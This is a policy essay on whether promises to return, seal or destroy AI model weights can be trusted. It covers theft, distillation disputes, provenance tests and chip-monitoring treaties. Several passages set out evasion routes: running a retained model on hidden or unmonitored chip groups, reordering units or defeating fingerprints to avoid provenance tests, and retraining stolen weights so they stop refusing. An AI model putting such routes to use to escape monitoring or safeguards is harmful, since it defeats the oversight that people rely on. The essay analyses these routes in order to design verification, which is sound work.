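A may learn about a retained copy from someone who has seen it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a large programme to make them. The treaty had no inspections, and Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the programme. One of the most important, Vladimir Pasechnik, didn't reach Britain until 1989, fourteen years after the treaty took effect.

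In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan after a family dispute. Iraqi officials then led inspectors to more than half a million pages about those programmes, stored in boxes at a chicken farm, and blamed Kamel for hiding them. Iraq had kept the documents from the inspectors for four years, and they might not have found them if Kamel had not fled.

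Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. This turned out to be largely true, but it did little to change American views. A defector can tell inspectors where to find a surviving copy, but he can't show that every copy is gone, because there may be others he didn't know about.

Intercepted messages can show that a secret has reached an adversary. In 1949 American codebreakers deciphered part of a 1944 Soviet telegram that drew on a scientific paper about separating uranium. Investigators traced the paper to its author, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and spied for the Soviet Union. The telegram was strong evidence because it matched a particular document, but the codebreakers read it too late to keep the contents secret.

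A might also notice B using the file. Suppose B would send a patrol through the radar gap in three months out of ten if it had the scans, and in one month out of ten if it didn't. If A initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B has the scans, seeing a patrol one month raises that to 75 per cent. But B can supply an innocent explanation. During the Second World War, the British sometimes sent a reconnaissance plane over a convoy they had already located by reading coded messages, so that the enemy would think the plane had found it. B could likewise send a fishing boat through the gap first, so that A would think the boat had found it.

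A can more easily tell whether B has used the file if it contains a false detail. Mapmakers have long drawn fake streets to catch rivals who copy their maps. If the file describes a gap that doesn't exist, a patrol that heads straight for it has probably relied on the file. The false detail survives even if B retypes every page. But A has to plant it before the file goes missing and make sure its own officers don't rely on it.

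*Marked copies* can help show where a leak came from. If A lends the file to several allies, it can vary the wording slightly in each copy. Two possible wordings in each of ten places are enough for 1,024 versions. If a page with the wording from B's copy appears in a newspaper, A knows to ask B about it. But two recipients who compare their copies can find the differences, and someone who paraphrases the page may remove them.

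The marks also don't show when the leak happened. If B returned its copy in March and the page appears in June, B may have kept a scan. But someone could equally have stolen the page from B in February, before the minister made his promise, and B might not know which of these happened.

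## How model weights differ from documents

Suppose that B had copied the weights of an AI model that A's government trained, instead of a file on A's radar. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. B's minister could make the same promise, and A would want the same four duties from him. But weights are far bigger than a document, nobody can read them, and they are useless without the right computers. These differences affect how far A can believe the minister.

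### Size

Developers describe a model's size by its number of weights, or *parameters*. A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link that steadily carries one gigabit (a billion bits) a second can move it in just under four and a half hours.

The size also depends on how precisely the developer stores each number. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an *open-weight* model, meaning that anybody may download its weights. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot trained it to work with four-bit numbers, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes. If nearly all the weights are stored this way, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, less than the trillion-parameter model above.

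| Material | Size | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 scanned pages, 1 megabyte each | 0.3 gigabytes | 2.4 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Kimi K3, four bits per parameter | 1.4 terabytes | 3.1 hours | 13 days |
| One trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |

An owner can therefore slow a thief down by limiting how much data may leave the computers that store its weights. If a theft takes 18 days, A has a fair chance of noticing it. But the limit applies only to A's computers, so once B has the weights, it can copy them over its own network as fast as it likes or put them on a pocket-sized drive.

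The model's size still helps A a little after the theft. B could hide a few radar coordinates in a sensor's spare memory, but it would need two terabytes to hide the model. A fragment of the model is also less useful than a fragment of the radar file. One page of the file might show B the widest gap, whereas a model with a third of its layers missing would probably produce nonsense until someone retrained it. These differences make the minister's promise slightly easier to believe, but B's data centres probably have room for thousands of copies.

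### Using a copy

B's officers can remember where a radar gap is for years, but nobody can memorize a trillion weights, which would take about 32,000 years to read aloud at one a second. If B erases every copy, its people can't recreate the weights from memory, so the minister doesn't have to promise that anyone will forget them. If B's people also copied A's notes, they may remember how A designed or trained the model, just as they might remember the radar gap.

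B also needs specialised chips with a lot of fast memory to run a large model at a useful speed. Nvidia's B300 data-centre chip has 288 gigabytes. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill almost five of these chips, and the model needs more memory for the text it is processing, so a realistic minimum is a server with eight. Such a server draws about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as five electric kettles. A service with millions of users would need far more servers.

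Chips leave traces that files don't, because somebody has to manufacture, ship and power them. Quartz (2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand to build Kimi K3. If he was right, American officials had tracked hardware into a third country. But he made the accusation six days after Moonshot announced the model, and finding a server doesn't show whose weights are running on it.

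A is thus more likely to notice B using the model if B uses it widely. In the earlier example, B stood to lose 65 if A discovered a breach. Suppose a national service built on A's model would be worth 30 to B, with a 60 per cent chance of discovery. B's expected loss would be 39, so it wouldn't launch the service. Running the model on one hidden server might be worth only 2, but with a 2 per cent chance of discovery B's expected loss would be 1.3, so it would run the server.

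Whether A can tolerate one hidden server depends on what the model can do. A commercial rival couldn't serve many customers from one server. But if the model is good at breaking into computer networks, B's intelligence service might need only a few successful break-ins.

### A lead fades, but a danger may not

Stolen weights may be valuable because they put B ahead of its competitors. That value falls as other developers catch up, especially as they publish comparable models that B could download legally.

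Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). That was slightly more than in October 2025, and Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months. It bases these estimates on an index that combines many tests of ability. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index when it came out in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

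Suppose B has a copy of A's model weights, and they are better than anything B could download. This advantage is worth 12 a month to B at first and falls steadily to zero over four months, so the copy is worth 24 on the first day but only 6 after two months. If B would lose 65 by being caught with the copy, it has reason to delete it on the first day only if the chance of discovery is at least 0.37. After two months, a chance of 0.09 is enough. If A cares only about its lead, a promise to keep the weights sealed for four months is worth nearly as much as a promise to destroy them.

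A shouldn't count on exactly four months, because the figure is an average for released models and a thief may take an unreleased one. Some abilities also spread more slowly, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July and found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models. Yet in Arena's blind tests, developers had preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, the work on the visible part of websites.

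Dangerous abilities don't fade in the same way. A model that can help someone make a virus more infectious will still be able to in ten years, long after its developer has replaced it. The danger may even grow as chips get cheaper and more people can afford to run the model. Some dangers shrink because software companies fix the flaws that an old model can exploit. If everyone can download an equally dangerous model, B's copy adds little to the total risk, though that gives A little reassurance.

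A company that offers its model online can block dangerous requests and close a customer's account. Someone with the weights can run the model without either control, and can often train it to stop refusing such requests.

The minister's promise may therefore need to last a few months if A is protecting a lead, but indefinitely if A is worried about a danger. An indefinite promise about the model is at least as hard to believe as one about the radar file, and A can't make the stolen model harmless by moving some stations, as it could with the file.

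### What survives deletion

B can also make new models from A's. It can *fine-tune* the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as naval plans. B can also compress the model by storing each number in fewer bits or removing parts that contribute little, or average its weights with those of a related model. Each method produces a new file with a new hash. The minister could truthfully announce that A's file was gone while B's navy went on using a fine-tuned version.

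In distillation, a new model, called the *student*, learns from an existing model's answers without copying its weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, and they also use each other's. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling, and that Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so this needn't involve theft. But Inkling and Composer 2 would still exist even if Kimi's developer, Moonshot, could erase every copy of Kimi.

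A holder may not need the weights for long. Suppose B wants 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each (a *token* is a word or part of a word), and one server produces 5,000 tokens a second. One server would finish in about 37 days, and forty servers in less than a day. B could then erase the weights, pass every test of erasure, and still train its student on the answers. A promise to delete weights therefore protects less the longer the holder has had them.

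### The distillation allegations of 2026

American companies and agencies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. These accusations concern answers that the models gave to users, not theft of the weights.

According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work and that Chinese companies were using unauthorised resellers to get around OpenAI's controls. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said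 that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters. In July, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

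On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies in an advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory listed which American models each company had targeted and described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies work, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six immediately answered requests for comment, Shepard (2026) reports in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*.

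China's Commerce Ministry said in a statement on Kimi K3 that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. After the September advisory, it called distillation a neutral and common technique and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run *Global Times* article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The Foreign Ministry's reply didn't address the claims about individual companies, as The Next Web notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

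Outsiders can't check most of the American evidence, which is largely account records, and the accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Computer Weekly adds that American developers have themselves been sued for training on other people's work without permission. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* provides more independent evidence. It describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which showed researchers and companies training models on American models' answers. The review supports the claim that this practice, called distillation, is widespread, but not every claim about a particular company. Reuters also notes that distillation isn't illegal and can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

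A distiller without the weights has to keep querying the owner's model, and the owner can look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). With its own copy, B could query the model as much as its chips allowed, and A would have no record of it. B could also see the probability the model gave to every possible next token, which makes training the student model more efficient.

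### Recognising a copy

A may be able to show that a suspect model was derived from A's model. Training starts from random numbers, and two models that start from different numbers normally end up with unrelated weights, even if they are trained on the same text. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights still resemble those of the original.

An examiner can test for this by comparing the units in one model's layer with the units in the same positions in the other's. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so if the models are unrelated, the actual order should match no better than a shuffled one. The chance of unrelated models matching better in their actual order than in all of 9,999 random shuffles is one in 10,000.

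Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, applied tests of this kind to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked after a good deal of fine-tuning. A holder could defeat the simplest tests by reordering the units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged, so the researchers also developed a test that matches units by how they respond. This test could also show which parts of a larger Llama model Meta had used to make a smaller one.

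But B is unlikely to hand over its weights for comparison. If B offers the model to the public, A can question it instead. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on models' tendency to remember best what they saw last in training. If A shuffled its training texts at random, an unrelated model shouldn't remember the later ones better. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of an unrelated model giving a result at least as strong was about one in 100 million or less. Their main method needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to particular texts, which B could refuse to reveal.

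A could also plant a *fingerprint* before any theft by training its model to give an odd answer to a secret phrase, much as a mapmaker adds a false street to detect copying. Fingerprints can survive ordinary fine-tuning, but a holder who expects one can try to get around it. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful.

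Distilled models are harder to trace. A student model that starts from its own random weights doesn't contain its teacher's weights, so comparing the two can fail to reveal the connection. The student's answers may contain clues. Users noticed in January 2026 that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. This is weak evidence of deliberate distillation, since a model could pick up the name from conversations with Claude posted online.

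A false match could lead A to punish an honest B. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro model derived from Alibaba's Qwen, citing a correlation of 0.927 on a statistical measure of their weights. Huawei denied it, and critics objected that the measure also gave high scores to models with no known connection. Before relying on any test, A should find out how often it falsely matches unrelated models.

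All of these methods require access to a model or its answers, so A cannot use them if B keeps the weights on one hidden server and publishes nothing.

### LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights under a licence that barred them from using the weights commercially or passing them on. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to a torrent of the weights, a form of file sharing in which people who download a file also supply it to others. The weights totalled about 220 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in half an hour.

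Meta kept accepting applications from researchers and sent takedown notices to websites that hosted the weights or helped people download them. The notices could not remove copies people had already downloaded. Within weeks, a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned it on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600, and called the result Alpaca. They soon took down their public demo, but other people already had the training data and the code.

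Meta had relied on every recipient to follow the terms. If it had approved 1,000 people by then, and each had a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 86 per cent.

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a compressed 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Its answers resembled those of models from the French company Mistral, and people guessed at where it came from. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said it was an old model Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2, and that the leaked version carried a watermark. The terms of the customer's access aren't public.

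Mensch suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that the poster might consider crediting Mistral. He didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files. By then users had downloaded Miqu, and some later converted the compressed files to a standard format and merged them with other models. The watermark may have helped Mistral identify the customer, but it couldn't help recover the copies.

Both companies were able to move on. Meta released Llama 2 that July with a licence that allowed most commercial use, and Mistral launched a stronger model about a month after the Miqu leak. A newer model can make up for a lost lead, but it wouldn't have prevented harm if the leaked weights had been dangerous.

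## Return-or-destroy agreements over model weights

Meta and Mistral couldn't bargain for the return of their leaked weights because they didn't know who had downloaded them. An owner that knows who has its weights can at least ask the holder to promise to return or destroy them. How much the owner should trust that promise depends on what the holder wants the model for and what the holder would lose by keeping a copy.

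The three agreements in the table and their numbers are invented. As before, G is the value of a secret copy to the holder, q is the chance that the other side discovers it, L is the penalty, and V is the value of each further year of dealings. With δ at 0.9, future dealings are worth 9V in total.

| Who promises | G | L | V | Loss if discovered | Lowest q at which the promise holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
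| A state that stole the weights | 15 | 20 | 5 | 65 | 0.23 |
| An institute that borrowed them for testing | 2 | 10 | 8 | 82 | 0.02 |
| A rival giving up its own model under a treaty | 50 | 30 | 10 | 120 | 0.42 |

### A thief promises to delete

B's intelligence service has stolen the weights of A's best model, and B's foreign minister promises to delete them. A still has the original. B has the stolen file, probably a backup and a working copy in a data centre, and perhaps a fine-tuned version. A doesn't know how many copies there are, and the minister may not know either.

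B's spies want the model for breaking into foreign networks, which they can do with one hidden server. If A has a 3 per cent chance of discovering the server, B's expected loss is about 2, far less than the 15 the copy is worth, so A shouldn't rely on the promise.

B took the irreversible step when it copied the file out of A's network, because A could no longer count the copies. B could still do more irreversible harm by publishing the weights, but its promise not to publish is easier to believe. Suppose publication would be worth 5 to B, and A would have a 60 per cent chance of tracing the published model to B. B would expect to lose 39, so it has good reason not to publish. The same promise gives A fair protection against publication but almost none against espionage.

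An inspector could confirm that a drive that B presented contained A's weights, and then watch B melt the drive. She couldn't establish that B had no other copy, or that B hadn't already distilled the model. A might gain more by asking B how it stole the weights, because A can test that answer on its own network.

### A testing institute promises to delete

Suppose instead that A lends the weights to a friendly government's testing institute to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The institute promises to delete them when it finishes. Besides A's own copies, there are copies on the institute's test machines, probably in its backups, and perhaps with a contractor. A knows when it sent the file and to whom, and it can use the loan agreement to limit the number of copies.

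The institute sells nothing, so keeping a copy of the weights would be worth little to it, and developers would stop lending it models if they caught it doing so. Even a 2 or 3 per cent chance of discovery is therefore enough to make its promise to return or destroy them credible.

But the institute belongs to a government with an intelligence service, which might value the copy at 15, as B's did. The promise would then need a q of at least 0.18. A should therefore worry less about the institute's director than about who else could get access to the copy.

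A cannot undo sending the file in readable form, but it controls when to send it. Before doing so, it could run some tests itself or let the institute query the model over a network. After a loan, an inspector could compare the institute's machines with the agreed list, check that small devices have been erased, and read the access logs, which are stronger evidence if A's own equipment recorded them.

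In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues examine agreements in which one state gives another AI-related knowledge. They conclude that these agreements are limited mainly by whether the recipient can credibly show that it won't use the knowledge against the sender. They expect better technical checks to help only a little in the next few years, so the sender must be willing to accept the remaining risk.

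### Rivals promise to give up their own models

In the third agreement, A and B sign a treaty limiting AI, and each promises to destroy or seal its own most capable models. The developers have copies in storage, in backups and in the data centres that serve their customers. Researchers have experimental versions, and thieves may have copies too.

A retained copy is worth far more here than in the other cases, because if A keeps its promise, B could be the only state with such a model. In the example, B keeps its promise only if q is at least 0.42.

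If B keeps a model, it is most likely to be discovered through someone who knows. If 300 people know, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is about 26 per cent. Over three years it is about 59 per cent, though a penalty three years away deters B less. If only five people know, the chance is about 0.5 per cent a year.

A cannot recover its own weights after deleting them, so if B has secretly kept a model, A can catch up only by training a new one. The two sides could delete their models one at a time, but B could still copy every model before deleting the first. Returning a file in batches has the same flaw.

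Inspectors could watch each side destroy its declared copies, interview engineers, and check that large data centres had stopped offering the models to customers, but they couldn't show that nobody had kept a copy on a drive.

### What the verification studies cover

Published studies of AI verification focus more on chips and training than on stored files. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that nobody is using them for a large training run, and making sure that tests of a model are genuine. They consider stored weights when they discuss how to monitor every running copy of a model. They suggest that one promising approach is to use strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and to watch that data centre closely.

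A return-or-destroy agreement over model weights works only if nobody has taken a copy beforehand. It is much better suited to a new model, whose developer can guard the weights from the first day of training, than to a stolen one.

Harack and colleagues list the difficulty of proving a negative among the basic problems of AI verification. They prefer agreements about how states create models to agreements about how states use them, and they favour controlling hardware because it is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, likewise recommends starting with computing power, since data and algorithms are easy to copy. The brief doesn't discuss stored weights or how to verify their deletion.

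The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban large new training runs but let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from running models whose weights are already public.

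These works agree on a good deal, but they aren't independent. Aaron Scher contributed to all three of the longer ones and took part in the expert discussion behind the UN brief.

### Counting chips instead of copies

The main alternative to hunting for copies is to monitor the computing power needed to run them. Like the patrol boat, and unlike the radar file, a chip is something B can't duplicate by copying. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start counting chips at the factory.

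The draft treaty measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip. Each state would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site. The state would then submit a register giving the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update it every 90 days. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and approval. Even a broken chip would stay on the register until the treaty's technical body certified its destruction.

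Inspectors would compare the register with sales records, satellite images and electricity use. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, which is hard to hide. If one side suspected an undeclared site, it could ask for a *challenge inspection*, and the other would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval. In the meantime, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site.

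A party could not empty a large data centre unnoticed in twenty-four hours, so the inspectors would find the chips. They might miss the weights, however, because that is enough time to send a two-terabyte model over a one-gigabit line five times.

The draft also allows a challenge inspection only if both founding members of the treaty's governing council, the United States and China, approve it, so either could block an inspection of itself. A refusal would make the other side suspicious, but even an honest state might refuse, as with the search of B's intelligence service.

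The last step is to find out what the registered chips are doing. An operator can declare every job, and inspectors can rerun a sample of them in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results match. They then add up the *chip-hours*, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, and see how many remain unexplained.

Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator accounts for all but 100,000 of them. The draft limits a training run to 10²⁴ calculations, which it estimates would take sixteen H100s two years, or about 280,000 chip-hours. The unexplained 100,000 chip-hours are too few for a banned training run, but enough to run a hidden model on eight groups of sixteen chips for the whole month.

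The main difficulty in applying chip monitoring to a promise about weights is that the proposals try to detect training, while a holder that has kept a finished model only has to run it (*inference*). Some of the best methods deliberately allow inference. Chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to answer questions, so Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still answer questions but couldn't usefully join a larger training run. The limit would slow anyone trying to send the weights elsewhere, but it wouldn't stop B from using a model it already had.

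Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. In August 2025, they thought this mattered little because existing models weren't obviously capable enough to be dangerous. That reason becomes weaker the longer governments wait to limit AI.

Inspectors need to see inside a chip to find out which model it is running. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that power meters and network monitors can't show this. A secure processor attached to each chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared job, and destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips, but other experts are less hopeful. The UN brief reports estimates for hardware that rival states could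 rely on, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### Hidden chips, smaller models and falling costs

A state could run a retained model on unregistered chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for 6,250 clusters of sixteen. The treaty's drafters expect to find clusters of 10,000 chips on its first day, but clusters of 100 only after about 100 days and clusters of sixteen in the second year. The state might also rent chips in a country outside the treaty.

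B might not need to hide anything, because the draft allows groups of up to sixteen H100s without monitoring. The draft measures these groups by speed, which matters most for training, but running a finished model also requires enough memory to hold it. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes, slightly less than the 1.4 that Kimi K3 needs. Nvidia's H200 is no faster than the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so sixteen of them have about 2.3 terabytes and could run the model. A treaty meant to detect retained copies would also need to limit memory.

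Holders can also make models smaller. Suppose that every year engineers halve the memory needed for a given level of ability. In five years, a model as capable as one that needs 1.4 terabytes today would need about 44 gigabytes, small enough for a single chip. B could use the stolen file to train that smaller model.

Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes sixteen H100s two years to train today would take them 27 days three years from now. Ordinary home computers might eventually be enough, and the drafters doubt that governments could or should monitor those.

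Their answer is to restrict research that makes training more efficient, which they admit is normally a bad idea. This might slow the decline in training costs, but it would also require governments to supervise what scientists study and publish. That seems excessive if the only aim is to enforce a promise about one stolen model. The restrictions would make more sense as part of a treaty whose members already wanted to stop progress towards more dangerous systems.

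Chip monitoring can still help by making a retained copy less useful. Suppose it prevents B from offering its hidden model to companies and government departments, reducing the copy's value from 50 to 20. The minimum q that gives B reason to keep its treaty promise then falls from 0.42 to 0.17. However, a smaller operation may also be harder to detect, because fewer people might report it. If 50 people know about the model instead of 300, the yearly chance of a report falls from 26 per cent to about 5 per cent.

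### Lending a model without handing over a readable copy

An owner that hasn't yet lent its weights has better options than asking for their deletion afterwards.

The simplest arrangement is inspection in place, in which the institute's staff question the model at A's data centre. The institute never has a copy, but it has to trust A to show it the right model. A might substitute a harmless version, or record the questions and train the model to pass next time. To guard against substitution, A can commit to a hash of the weights, and inspectors can check that both the model under test and the one A offers its customers match it.

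With *protected hardware*, neither side controls the whole test. A sends encrypted weights to a protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, and the institute sends encrypted questions. The chip decrypts both internally, runs only a program that both sides have approved, and releases only the agreed results. Some Nvidia chips already offer trusted execution environments.

Both sides must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and their own engineers' review of the program. They must also trust that whoever has the machine can't break into it. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board has similar doubts. The two sides could put the chips in a neutral data centre that they build and guard together, but they would then have to trust each other's builders and guards.

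A and the institute could also *split the key*, so that neither can decrypt the weights alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir described an elegant way to do this in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Suppose the key is the number 5. A draws a sloping straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, and gives each participant one point on the line. Someone with one point learns nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Any two participants can draw the line and read off the key. (Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic that wraps around, but the idea is the same.)

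If A and the institute have the only two points, either can prevent the other from opening the file. But if either loses its point, neither can ever open the file again. If each has a 2 per cent chance of losing its point in any year, there is about an 18 per cent chance that they can't open the file after five years. Giving a third point to an equally careful neutral state reduces this to under 3 per cent. But then the neutral state and the institute could open the file without A, so A has to trust them not to work together.

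Splitting the key protects only the stored file. Once the participants combine their points and decrypt the weights, whoever controls the computer can copy them, so a split key works best with protected hardware. Harack and colleagues describe a related arrangement in which both sides encrypt the model in turn before testing it.

They also discuss tying the weights to particular chips, a more speculative idea for weapons with AI on board. Tiny manufacturing differences can give each chip its own secret key, which never leaves the chip. Both sides would watch the encrypted model being loaded in a secure building, to make sure nobody made another copy. After that, the file would be useless on any other machine.

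If this worked, A could lend the institute a server instead of a file. The institute would give up the model by returning the server, just as B gives up A's patrol boat by returning it. Both sides would have to trust the chip's design and the people who watched the loading. A also couldn't easily update the model. The institute could still keep the model's answers and train a student model on them, so A would also want to limit how many answers it could collect.

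None of these methods helps if B already has the weights in readable form. B could let A's inspectors watch it load a stolen copy onto a locked chip, and keep another copy on an ordinary drive.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would make such loans routine. Developers would have to give its technical body, on request, copies of models from monitored training runs. Under one article, states would not get access to models they didn't train unless the model's owner agreed. Another requires the technical body to pass all the information it receives to the United States and China. The final text would need to make clear that this information excludes weights. Otherwise, the technical body might have to pass an American developer's model to China.

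### Sealing or destroying under a pause

Under a treaty that pauses AI development, the parties might prefer to seal their models so that they can use them again when the pause ends. But keeping the models usable also makes it easier for the parties to cheat.

Suppose inspectors visit B once a month and have a 50 per cent chance of noticing a violation on each visit. If B has sealed its model, it could break the seal and have the model running within a week, before the next visit. If B has destroyed the model and needs six months to train another, the inspectors have about a 98 per cent chance of noticing before B finishes (1 − 0.5⁶). Destruction thus forces a state that changes its mind to train a new model, which chip monitoring is good at detecting.

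This assumes that B destroyed every copy. If B meant to cheat from the start, it could have kept a secret copy under either arrangement. Destruction mainly protects A if B is honest when it signs but has a different government or is at war three years later.

The protection weakens with time. If research continues and the computing needed to train a given model falls to a third every year, after five years B could replace a destroyed model with 1/243 of the original computing. A training run that once needed 100,000 chips for six months would need about 400 for the same period. Inspectors would find that run much harder to notice, so they would have to monitor smaller and smaller sites.

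Destroying a model also means giving up something that can help doctors and programmers as well as spies, and the side with the better model loses more. Scher and colleagues made a similar tradeoff when they chose to monitor AI chips instead of destroying them all, so that people could keep using existing models. They accepted that destroying the chips would give the world much more warning of a violation, perhaps a decade or more.

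The value of sealing a model also depends on how long the pause lasts. A sealed model might still be among the best after a year, but after twenty its developer would probably rather train a new one. Sealing the old model would then have preserved little of value, while leaving a temptation to cheat. Scher and colleagues want a treaty of unlimited duration and think the pause might have to last decades.

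In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a shorter first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A fixed term is easy to verify, but Finke notes that developers might spend the last part preparing to race.

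A fixed term also makes a promise about weights less credible. In the treaty example, B expected to lose 120 if A discovered its copy, and 90 of that came from continued dealings. If those dealings are certain to stop after five years, they are worth only about 37, and the lowest q that keeps B honest rises from 0.42 to 0.75. With two years left, B would lose only about 47 in total, which is less than the copy is worth, so even certain discovery wouldn't deter it. A good chance of renewal would help, because B would then still have future dealings to lose.

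Both proposals let a state withdraw early. Finke suggests four months' notice, about the shortest time it has taken to build a leading AI data centre, so that members can withdraw in time to stay ahead of a country outside the treaty that starts building one. But a member that withdraws with a sealed model and working chips wouldn't have to build anything, and could start using the model the day it left.

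The draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter. A state would have to give a year's notice before leaving. It would also have to hand over or disable its larger groups of chips, its equipment for making advanced chips, and other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The draft doesn't make clear whether these assets include weights. If they don't, the state could leave with its sealed models and run some of them on the small groups of chips it is allowed to keep.

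The drafters also mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. Split keys could do something similar for sealed weights. If A and B each held half of the key to B's model, B couldn't use the sealed copy without A's consent, and A could effectively destroy the copy by deleting its half. But B would have to accept that a hostile government in A could destroy a valuable model at will. B might agree if it had the same power over A's model, although the side with the better model would still risk more.

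Mistrustful governments would probably start with something much less ambitious. Scher and colleagues describe one possible path in which the United States and China first issue a joint declaration and later exchange confidential reports once a year. The reports would describe what each country's most important AI systems can do, which hardware they use and where the data centres are, but would explicitly exclude the weights. Each side would at least learn which models to ask about if it later wanted a promise to seal or destroy them.
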